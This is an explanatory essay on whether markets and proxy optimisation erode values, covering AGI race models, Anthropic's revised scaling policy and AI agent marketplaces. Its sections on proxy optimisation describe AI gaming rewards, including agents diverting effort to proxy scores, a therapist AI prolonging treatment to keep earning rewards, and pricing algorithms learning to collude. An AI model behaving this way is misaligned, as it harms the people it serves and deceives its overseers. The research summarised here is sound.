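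She could also mention the fault, cut her price by £10 and keep all her customers. This too costs her £10,000, or £10 a car. So she will be honest if she values being honest with each buyer at more than £10, whether she has two competitors or 200.

In general, a supplier chooses her conduct, a, so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

A higher a means more ethical conduct. W(a) is the good this conduct does per unit sold, and α is the weight she gives that good relative to profit. The cost of producing a unit is c(a), and φ(a) is what her conduct costs each buyer, in money. The dashes mark the effect of a small increase in a. She therefore raises her standards until the extra good, as she values it, equals the extra production cost plus the price cut needed to keep her customers. If buyers like ethical conduct, φ′ is negative, and she can charge more for it.

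The condition does not depend on the number of competitors or the demand the dealer faces, so Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result. It does not imply that firms behave well, since a dealer with no conscience (α = 0) hides the fault in both markets. The model also takes everybody's values as given, so it addresses whether competition subordinates values but not whether it erodes them.

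The cancellation depends on three assumptions:

- The supplier's concern grows in proportion to her sales, so that misleading 200 buyers troubles her twice as much as misleading 100.
- She is free to change her price.
- The cost of behaving better also grows in proportion to output, as it does when a farmer gives each hen more room. Dewatripont and Tirole call this constant returns to scale.

The first assumption fits people who care about consequences, but some people's morals work differently. Suppose the dealer wants to be an honest person, and one lie is as bad to her as a thousand. If competition leaves her with a larger business, she can make more profit by lying while her objection to lying stays the same, so her conduct gets worse. Her conduct improves if competition splits the same customers among more dealers, because she then has less to gain from lying.

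### Fixed prices and thin margins

Prices are often fixed. Suppose a health service pays every doctor the same fee per patient, and some patients want sick notes they aren't entitled to. A strict doctor can't make up for it by charging less, so she loses patients, and she loses more if there are other practices nearby. Competition doesn't lower the fee, so each lost patient costs her as much as before. In this case competition does worsen conduct, and so does a higher fee. If patients want a conscientious doctor, however, competition and a higher fee both improve conduct, because doctors who can't compete on price compete by being conscientious.

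Thin profit margins cause a similar problem. If competition leaves the dealer only £5 on each car, she can't cut her price by £10 without losing money. She may accept the loss, especially if she cares about total harm and wants to win customers from less honest dealers, but she will eventually run out of cash. Non-profits price at cost, so any price cut loses them money. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers favour bad conduct and competition is intense, every supplier's standards approach those of the least ethical firm. A single for-profit firm entering a market of non-profits can have this effect.

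There is some evidence of this in American hospitals. In a study cited by Dewatripont and Tirole, Arnould and colleagues found that non-profit hospitals facing more for-profit competition gave financial results more weight when deciding what to pay managers and whether to replace them. This suggests the hospitals' priorities changed, but it doesn't establish that patients did worse.

Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments worried about ethics should usually leave competition alone and focus on how hard firms pursue profit, which can be influenced through managers' pay or a company's legal form, for example. They cite a study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised the short-term death rate by 10% among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. This is good evidence that ownership matters, but the study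 compares types of owner rather than levels of competition, so it doesn't test the irrelevance result. A laboratory market that Bartling and others ran in 2015 comes closer to testing it. Sellers chose both a price and whether to supply a clean or a polluting product, and more competition did not reduce their concern for the people the pollution would harm.

### When buyers can't tell firms apart

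A shopper may be willing to pay more for clothes made without child labour but not know which brands use it. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) change one assumption in the model to allow for this. In their version, buyers know how well an industry behaves on average but can't observe any single firm. A firm that improves its conduct then pays the whole cost but shares the benefit to the industry's reputation with all its competitors. Good conduct becomes what economists call a public good, and firms supply too little of it.

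In their worked example, identical firms sell the same product and each chooses its conduct so that

a − φ/n = α/(1 + a),

where n is the number of firms and φ is now a fixed number, the extra amount buyers will pay when average conduct rises by one unit. A small improvement in conduct adds a to the cost of each item. It raises the industry's average by only 1/n as much, so buyers pay only φ/n more. The firm's conscience has to cover the rest, and values the improvement at α/(1 + a).

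If α and φ are both 1, this rearranges to a² + (1 − 1/n)a − (1 + 1/n) = 0. With two firms, the solution is exactly 1. The last column shows firms with no conscience, for which α is 0 and conduct is 1/n.

| Number of firms | Buyers can observe each firm | Buyers see only the average | Buyers see only the average, and firms have no conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
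| 10 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Very many | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

A conscientious firm would choose 0.62 even if its buyers didn't care about ethics. Adding competitors therefore removes the buyers' influence but doesn't weaken the firm's own conscience.

The effect reverses when buyers want bad conduct. If patients can't tell which doctors write false sick notes, a lax doctor attracts hardly any extra patients, and the more doctors there are, the less reason each has to be lax.

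Baland and Ferroni support their assumption by citing scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, that damaged the reputation of a whole industry. They don't measure how much buyers know, and most industries probably fall between their two cases. Ethical labels can help by letting buyers identify the better firms. Shared ownership can also help, because a firm with a stake in its competitors' profits gains when the whole industry looks better.

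### Do purchases express what people value?

Buyers may also care about something without showing it when they shop. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, suppose that only a fraction β of buyers' moral concern reaches the market. The condition for a firm's conduct becomes

αW′(a) = c′(a) + βφ′(a).

If buyers favour good conduct and β is less than 1, firms behave worse than their customers would like. Competition does not change this, so the irrelevance result can hold even in a market that serves people's values badly.

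Ponthière and Stevens's evidence that β is below 1 is mixed. In a German study by Frey and Pirscher, a fair number of people said they cared about the welfare of farm animals but would not pay extra for it. Some may have thought that laws, rather than shoppers, should protect animal welfare. Ponthière and Stevens also rely on Falk and Szech's original mouse experiment, but this is weaker support because Bartling and colleagues later traced most of its result to repetition.

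Their other objection concerns firms near break-even, where Dewatripont and Tirole had already shown that competition can defeat ethical suppliers. Ponthière and Stevens think this makes the irrelevance result much less relevant to real economies. In their example, two firms sell to buyers who like ethical conduct, but only one of the firms has a conscience. When competition is weak, the conscientious firm chooses a standard of 1.75. As competition increases, its standard falls to 1.57, 1.34 and then 1.11, approaching the 1.00 that its competitor chooses purely because buyers will pay for it.

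Here competition removes the firm's conscience but leaves the buyers' influence, whereas in Baland and Ferroni's example it did the reverse. A market with thin margins and poorly informed buyers could lose both.

Ponthière and Stevens also call the irrelevance result "normatively mute", because it shows only that competition leaves conduct unchanged, not that the conduct is good or that a market does better than another institution would. They contrast the result with the view of the economist William Baumol, who thought that competition prevents firms from doing much good voluntarily, and approved of this because he found it "rather frightening" that managers might choose society's goals. He thought voters should set those goals through government, and that a responsible firm is one that doesn't lobby to undermine the rules.

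### A race between AI developers

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this as a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe ("doom" in the model) but slows the company down, which makes it less likely to build AGI first.

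If more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do this because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

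An example with invented figures shows how this works. Safe AGI is worth 100 to whichever company builds it, and a disaster costs every company 200. Three companies are racing, with a 40% chance of disaster. A fourth can expect to lose 80 if it stays out (40% of 200). If it joins, the risk rises to 42%, but it gains a one in four chance of winning. Its expected result is then

0.58 × ¼ × 100 − 0.42 × 200 = −69.5.

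It joins because −69.5 is better than −80, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

The irrelevance result doesn't imply that values survive in a race like this. The car dealer could make up for her honesty with a lower price, but a company that spends six more months on safety can't restore its chance of being first by charging less. Each new competitor lowers a company's chance of winning, but the prize doesn't shrink as the dealer's profit margin did. This makes the race similar to a market with fixed prices.

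The other two assumptions also look doubtful. A disaster could harm everyone even if the company that caused it had few customers, so a company that cares about the harm has no reason to care in proportion to its sales. Much safety research costs about the same for a million users as for a billion, so splitting the industry into smaller companies raises the cost of safety per user. A company that falls behind may also lose its investors, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies are being careful.

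These problems concern the race to be first. AI companies also sell ordinary subscriptions, for which the irrelevance result may hold quite well. For example, a company can adjust its price to match how far it protects its customers' data.

The race model also has less discouraging results. If one company can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response. A cautious public project could have the same effect. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, since they spend some of the extra on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies can race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. Slowing down together is harder if the companies can hide what their systems can do.

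### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this choice. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to stop developing and releasing a model that was about to become dangerous in a new way if the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a version of the replacement argument as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

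In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that this made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be impossible for any company to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called the highest level of security against model theft "currently not possible".

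Under the new policy, Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. It still promised to delay when it has a clear lead over everybody else. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will also delay until its own are as good. Neither promise covers the case where several companies are level and at least one is careless, which is when pressure to cut corners should be greatest according to the race model.

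Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem, but Holden Karnofsky, who led it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he does not see the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". He doubts that other companies would slow down if Anthropic did, and thinks a pause without clear proof of danger would look like crying wolf. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because admitting that a model was dangerous could have triggered a pause lasting years.

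Karnofsky disagrees most with the race model on this point. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down in response to a credible commitment, and he doesn't. What companies have done so far doesn't settle the question. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so competitors do sometimes follow, but publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

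In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also think it gives up a strong signal, since an actual pause would have shown governments how seriously the company took the danger. Eleven other companies have similar policies and may now weaken theirs. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

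But Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubt that the company would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one it wouldn't have followed.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, competition has subordinated its values rather than eroded them, because the company still recommends the stricter safeguards for the whole industry but won't adopt them alone. A company that had come to care more about revenue could give the same explanation. One way to tell the difference is whether Anthropic keeps its promise to delay when it has a clear lead, since competition would then be no excuse for going ahead, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead.

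Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and said commercial incentives were making the risks worse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees about the incentives but does not think the industry should regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for the slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

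One explanation for such appeals, based on the race model, is that a common rule lets every company be more careful without falling behind. A leading company could also want a rule that slows everyone to help preserve its lead. The most practical way to judge may be Baumol's standard for a responsible firm, which is whether the company keeps supporting the rules once legislators draft one that would remove its advantage.

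## Must optimising one objective damage the values it leaves out?

An organisation with no competitors can still damage values it cares about by rewarding what it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens. One of their examples is a school that ties teachers' pay to pupils' test scores, which reflect basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and much of speaking and writing. If an hour of drilling pays better than an hour of discussion, a teacher has a reason to cut the discussion. She may still value discussion as much as before, in which case that value has been subordinated rather than eroded.

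In their model, the best bonus for basic skills is

α = (v₁ − d·v₂) / (1 + rσ²h).

Here v₁ is what another hour of basic skills is worth to the school, v₂ is what another hour of higher-level thinking is worth, and d is how many hours of higher-level thinking a teacher drops for each hour of basic skills she adds. In the denominator, σ² is the random variation in scores, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and h is how much the bonus must rise to get one more hour of basic skills from her.

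Suppose, ignoring luck, that an hour of drilling basic skills is worth £30 and an hour of discussion that builds higher-level thinking is worth £40. If each added hour of drilling displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is £10, not £30. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£10. The school should then pay no bonus, since a negative one would reward teachers for lowering scores, which they could easily do. But if each added hour of drilling made room for an extra half-hour of discussion, the best bonus would be £50.

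Even a tiny bonus for one objective can damage another. Suppose a builder's client can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a careless job is worthless to her. He doesn't mind a certain amount of work, so for a fixed fee he will divide his time however she asks. If she adds any bonus for finishing on time, he stops taking care, because only the time he spends on speed earns him extra money. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is best in this case.

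The client knows what she could lose, so she holds back the bonus. Real firms seem to do something similar. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Their explanation is that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

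### An optimiser that never holds back

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a system with no such restraint. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), and assumes that people want more of each, so utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c(s) is the resources the state needs minus the resources available. Raising any attribute takes more resources. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, bₖ. The designers give the system a proxy for utility that rises with some attributes and omits the rest, and the system changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

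Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

Every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum at s*. The system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so s* could not have been its highest point.

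People might still come out ahead if the gains were large enough. The second theorem gives a condition under which they can't. It concerns the states that are both affordable and at least as good as some level u:

{s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

If this set is compact for every u, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a system can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without utility staying that low.

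"Compact" means roughly that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually exceeds the available resources or reaches a state worse than u. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives a case where this condition fails. Two attributes, x and y, require the same resources per unit, but people value y twice as much. A system that maximises only y keeps swapping x for y, and every swap is an improvement. The condition holds when such swaps eventually make people worse off, for example because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or requires more resources.

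### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the community's wellbeing (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as a proxy for utility.

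Suppose the site starts by showing posts in date order, which is good for diversity and wellbeing, at (1, 1, 7, 7), and that no attribute can fall below zero. (This starting point and floor are only for illustration, as the paper gives neither.) If the system draws C and D down evenly and divides the freed resources between A and B, this happens:

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | Utility |
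|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.00 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.00 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, then lowers it. Cutting C and D from 7 to 6 loses two units of utility but gains about 5.5, while cutting them from 1 to 0 loses the same two units and gains only 0.14. The proxy rises at every step, so someone who watched only the proxy could not tell that utility had peaked at 20.

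How much optimisation counts as mild depends on where the site starts. If it starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), every step does harm. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed similar curves when they trained AI models against a simplified reward.

### When do omitted values survive?

Some omitted values support the measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that every attribute uses up resources, so cutting one always frees something for the others. Suppose instead that each unit of community wellbeing also brings in half a unit of advertising revenue, because contented users come back. The system then settles at 3.3 units of wellbeing instead of zero. This is only about half of the 6.5 units that would be best for people, and the system still cuts diversity to zero.

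An omitted value that supports the objective therefore survives only as far as it does so, like the honesty of Smith's merchants. A system that optimises this month's revenue would also miss any contribution to revenue that takes years to appear. Hirsch similarly worried that markets were using up the conscientiousness they relied on.

The theorems also assume fixed resources. If the budget grew from 100 to 128, the system would end at (8, 8, 0, 0) and utility would return to 16. With any more growth, people would end up better off than they started, even with no diversity or wellbeing, though they would get only about 71% of the utility that the same resources could provide. Defenders of economic growth can argue much the same. But adding the attributes together assumes that enough revenue can make up for any loss of wellbeing, and growth can't make up for losing a value as essential as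 the builder's care was to his client.

The outcome also depends on how low each value can fall. In the example, diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero, so utility ends at 14.1. A site that began at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, would end up better off.

Neth therefore thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it leaves open whether the floors are low enough for people to end up worse off than they began. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do a lot of damage within such a limit.

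Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy pushes omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it must eventually leave people worse off than they are today. For example, a university department that counts publications may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if no number of insignificant papers would be as good as its present work, maximising the count will eventually leave the department worse off than it is now.

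Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur when this condition fails. On the recommendation site, a state with no diversity or one with no wellbeing could still reach a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes shared the resources equally. Because 17.3 is higher than the starting utility of 16, Actual Balance fails. Utility still falls to 14.1 because the system removes both diversity and wellbeing.

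Actual Balance is plausible for values such as health, which few people would give up entirely in exchange for anything else. But like the theorems, it concerns the end state of optimisation rather than how long it takes to get there, and people may intervene well before then.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how people could intervene at the right time. At (1, 1, 7, 7), a small amount of resources does seven times as much good when put into revenue or engagement as when put into diversity or wellbeing. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it does equal good in all four, so that is the time to switch the system off. In less balanced cases, people can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever is currently most valuable, as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than they can react or stop them from adjusting the proxy.

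As Neth points out, though, people who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall. This requires much less information, but the harm may show up late or have some other cause. Designers could also add minimum levels well above zero to the objective, at least for values they can measure.

### Including every value is not enough

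*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can include everything people care about and still fail if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and aims to serve more meals and satisfy more customers. If it gives meals enough weight, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as it can, leaving no customers satisfied.

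Their theorem applies when no attribute can grow without limit. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any efficient state, however bad, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute but whose optimisation still leads to that state. On the recommendation site, one of the worst efficient states is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that included all four values could therefore do more damage than the one that left out two.

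Smaller mistakes do less damage. If a weighted sum gives revenue and engagement three times too much weight, utility still ends at 17.9, above the starting 16. People end up worse off than they started only if the weights are more than seven times too high.

A competitive market is more like a proxy that gives people the wrong weights than one that leaves some people out. Negishi's weighted sum includes everyone's utility, but wealthier people usually get larger weights. Hammond's example of a dictator who consumes everything beyond what keeps his slaves alive shows how bad an efficient state can be. For goods that nobody can buy separately, such as the companionship that comes with a job, the market is closer to a proxy that leaves something out.

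Cross and colleagues also examine whether testing would catch a bad proxy. They imagine an AI agent that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. The agent's ratings match people's for the first three settings, but it rates the crash 1.0. It would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and would then choose the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single bad rating could still lead the agent to choose a crash.

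These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want.

### Treating a means as an end

Developers often work out an AI system's reward from people's choices, which can be misleading. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that common methods of learning rewards don't separate these motives, so they can reward the means as well as the end.

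They use a simple model to show how much harm this can do. An agent spends most of its time waiting, which earns nothing. Occasionally it reaches a preparatory step, which costs 1, and from there it can go on to a valuable goal before it has to wait again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 turns. A full cycle takes 102 turns and earns 99. Now suppose the agent has mistakenly learned a reward of 5 for being at the preparatory step:

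| Average per turn | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps going on to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Agent stays at the preparatory step | −1.00 | 5.00 |

The agent maximises its learned reward by never going on to the goal, which is the worst possible result for the people it is meant to help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

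In their example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a trained agent climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key it needed to finish the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who puts off washing her hands for one minute is making progress, so the therapist may learn to value that minute for its own sake. It could then keep her at one-minute exercises indefinitely, because curing her would end the rewards.

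Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their simple model. They expect the danger to arise in other settings where the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat but worth little in itself.

Money fits this description fairly well. Hayek thought hardly anyone wanted it for its own sake, but a system that maximises profit treats it as an end, and there is always more to earn. But the owners can still spend the profits on what they care about, so the harm comes when earning money uses up things that money can't buy back.

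### Can prices hold an AI agent back?

Unlike these models of optimisation, Pinter's includes market prices, and it provides a partial counterargument. When AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to a proxy score, workers have less AI to help them and their wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable.

With Pinter's illustrative numbers, if agents everywhere divert half their capacity, wages fall by 13% and an extra unit of useful AI work becomes worth 74% more to a firm. Most of this increase comes from scarcity, since the extra unit would be worth 59% more even if wages had stayed the same. An agent that gives the proxy score little enough weight diverts no capacity.

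Prices can also work across industries. If device makers expand their use of AI, software may become relatively scarce. Its price then rises, which gives the agents that write it more reason to write it properly.

Shared risk weakens this restraint, because diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, and the loss would destroy profits but not proxy scores. (The effect would disappear if the loss reduced profits and scores by the same proportion.)

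This can make diversion self-fulfilling. In one of Pinter's examples, in which the loss would destroy 99% of output, agents' expectations about total diversion turn out to be correct at three levels:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the loss | Share of profits firms can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

When agents expect little diversion, profits look fairly safe and they do mostly useful work, but when they expect a lot, profits look almost worthless and they pursue the proxy score. The technology and the agents' objectives are the same in both cases. The middle level, 35% diversion, is unstable because agents who expected slightly more would divert more still, until diversion reached 87%. The other two equilibria are stable.

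These numbers show only what is possible. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates produced a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios included much greater losses. This is weak evidence because nobody has yet measured most of these quantities, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

Agents divert less capacity when wages fall and more when wages rise, so checking them more closely may help less than firms expect. If every firm checks more, agents do more useful work and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which increases the agents' incentive to divert capacity again. In Pinter's model, firms can do better by jointly moving a little of their spending from new AI capacity to checking.

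Even when prices work well, they protect only what firms can sell. If AI agents neglect useful software, it becomes scarce and producing it pays better. But neglecting the wellbeing of an online community doesn't make improving it more profitable unless users or advertisers will pay for that.

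## Can AI allocate resources better than today's markets?

To arrange a purchase, somebody has to find out what is on sale, compare prices, agree terms and check that the other side keeps to them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of doing this, called transaction costs, shape how people organise firms and markets. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf, could do much of this work at very low cost.

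### Where the gains would come from

The simplest improvement AI could make is to help people search for better deals. Many people have phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. An AI agent that knew someone's usage could check every contract on the market and pick a better one. Agents could also bargain for people, who accept worse deals partly because they have other things to do. An agent could negotiate a holiday rental with 50 landlords at once, starting 18 months ahead.

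AI could improve matching because some of the best methods currently require too much work from people. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, every job seeker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and so on until the rejections stop. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But each side has to rank all its options, and few people could rank 1,000 jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think an AI agent could work out the ranking from a description in ordinary language.

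AI agents could also take account of values that markets now record badly. A property website lets a tenant filter by rent and number of bedrooms. She could tell an AI agent that she also wants to live near her mother and won't rent from a landlord who evicts families. That would help her find such a home, but she would still need to be able to afford it.

Making markets easier to use also causes problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, people apply for hundreds, and employers struggle to find the right person. Easier search may not lower prices either. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although many economists expected it to eliminate them. When products differ, an agent that finds exactly what a buyer likes may leave her less willing to switch to something cheaper, so the seller can charge more. Sellers can also make their prices harder to compare,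 and an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer buyers towards products that benefit the platform.

Some transaction costs are also enjoyable. In slides on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues mention an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes. An economist would normally count the trip as a cost, but for Vonnegut it was part of the benefit. Hirschman's point about haggling and regular customers applies here, since an agent that saves someone the errand also removes the conversation that comes with it.

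### What happened when agents traded

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents shopped for up to 100 invented customers among 300 invented businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Her agent searched, questioned the restaurants' agents and paid for an order. The researchers scored each purchase as

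U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of getting what she asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If her dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. Buying it for $9 at a suitable restaurant scores $13, while buying it for $9 at one with no outdoor seating scores −$9.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total possible. They did worse with an ordinary text search. The leading models still did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of things like seating.

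The agents made worse choices when search results were longer. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third, so a restaurant in this market would gain more from replying quickly than from cooking better food.

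This is the opposite of the patient, exhaustive search that Shahidi and colleagues describe. These models are all more than a year old, though, and newer ones may compare offers properly. The results show that good matches were possible once somebody else had solved the search problem, and that agents can't be assumed to solve it themselves.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Of the participants asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

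Anthropic ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

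That $27 difference only moved money from the buyer to the seller, and the same person got the bike either way. So a gap between agents can change who gains from a trade without making the market less efficient. The missing deals presumably did make it less efficient, because each would have suited both sides. Anthropic didn't compare agents with colleagues trading directly, so the experiment can't show whether the agents improved on an ordinary market.

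People with the weaker model didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for the others. If better agents cost more, richer people could get better prices as well as having more to spend, and poorer people might not realise they were losing out. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect the gap to widen if agents negotiate far more often than people do.

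### Sellers have algorithms too

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm tried different prices and learned from the profits. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually raised them again.

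Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £150 that day, but its rival then matches the cut and both earn £60 on each of the next two days. Undercutting therefore brings in £270 over three days, against £300 for leaving the price alone. An algorithm can learn to keep the price high by trial and error, without any concept of a cartel.

High prices move money from drivers to petrol stations, but they also prevent some worthwhile sales. If a litre costs £1.30 to supply and both stations charge £1.60, someone who would pay £1.50 goes without. That is a loss even when value is measured by willingness to pay, the market's own standard.

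The simulation used simple algorithms that needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, so it doesn't show how often collusion happens in real shops. But Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 study of collusion between large language models, so the problem isn't limited to simple algorithms.

### Could a computer replace prices?

If AI can work out what everyone wants, a government or a company might try to allocate goods directly. Economists argued about this long before AI. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist planner could not allocate machinery and materials efficiently, because without private owners these goods would have no real market prices. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, answered in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself.

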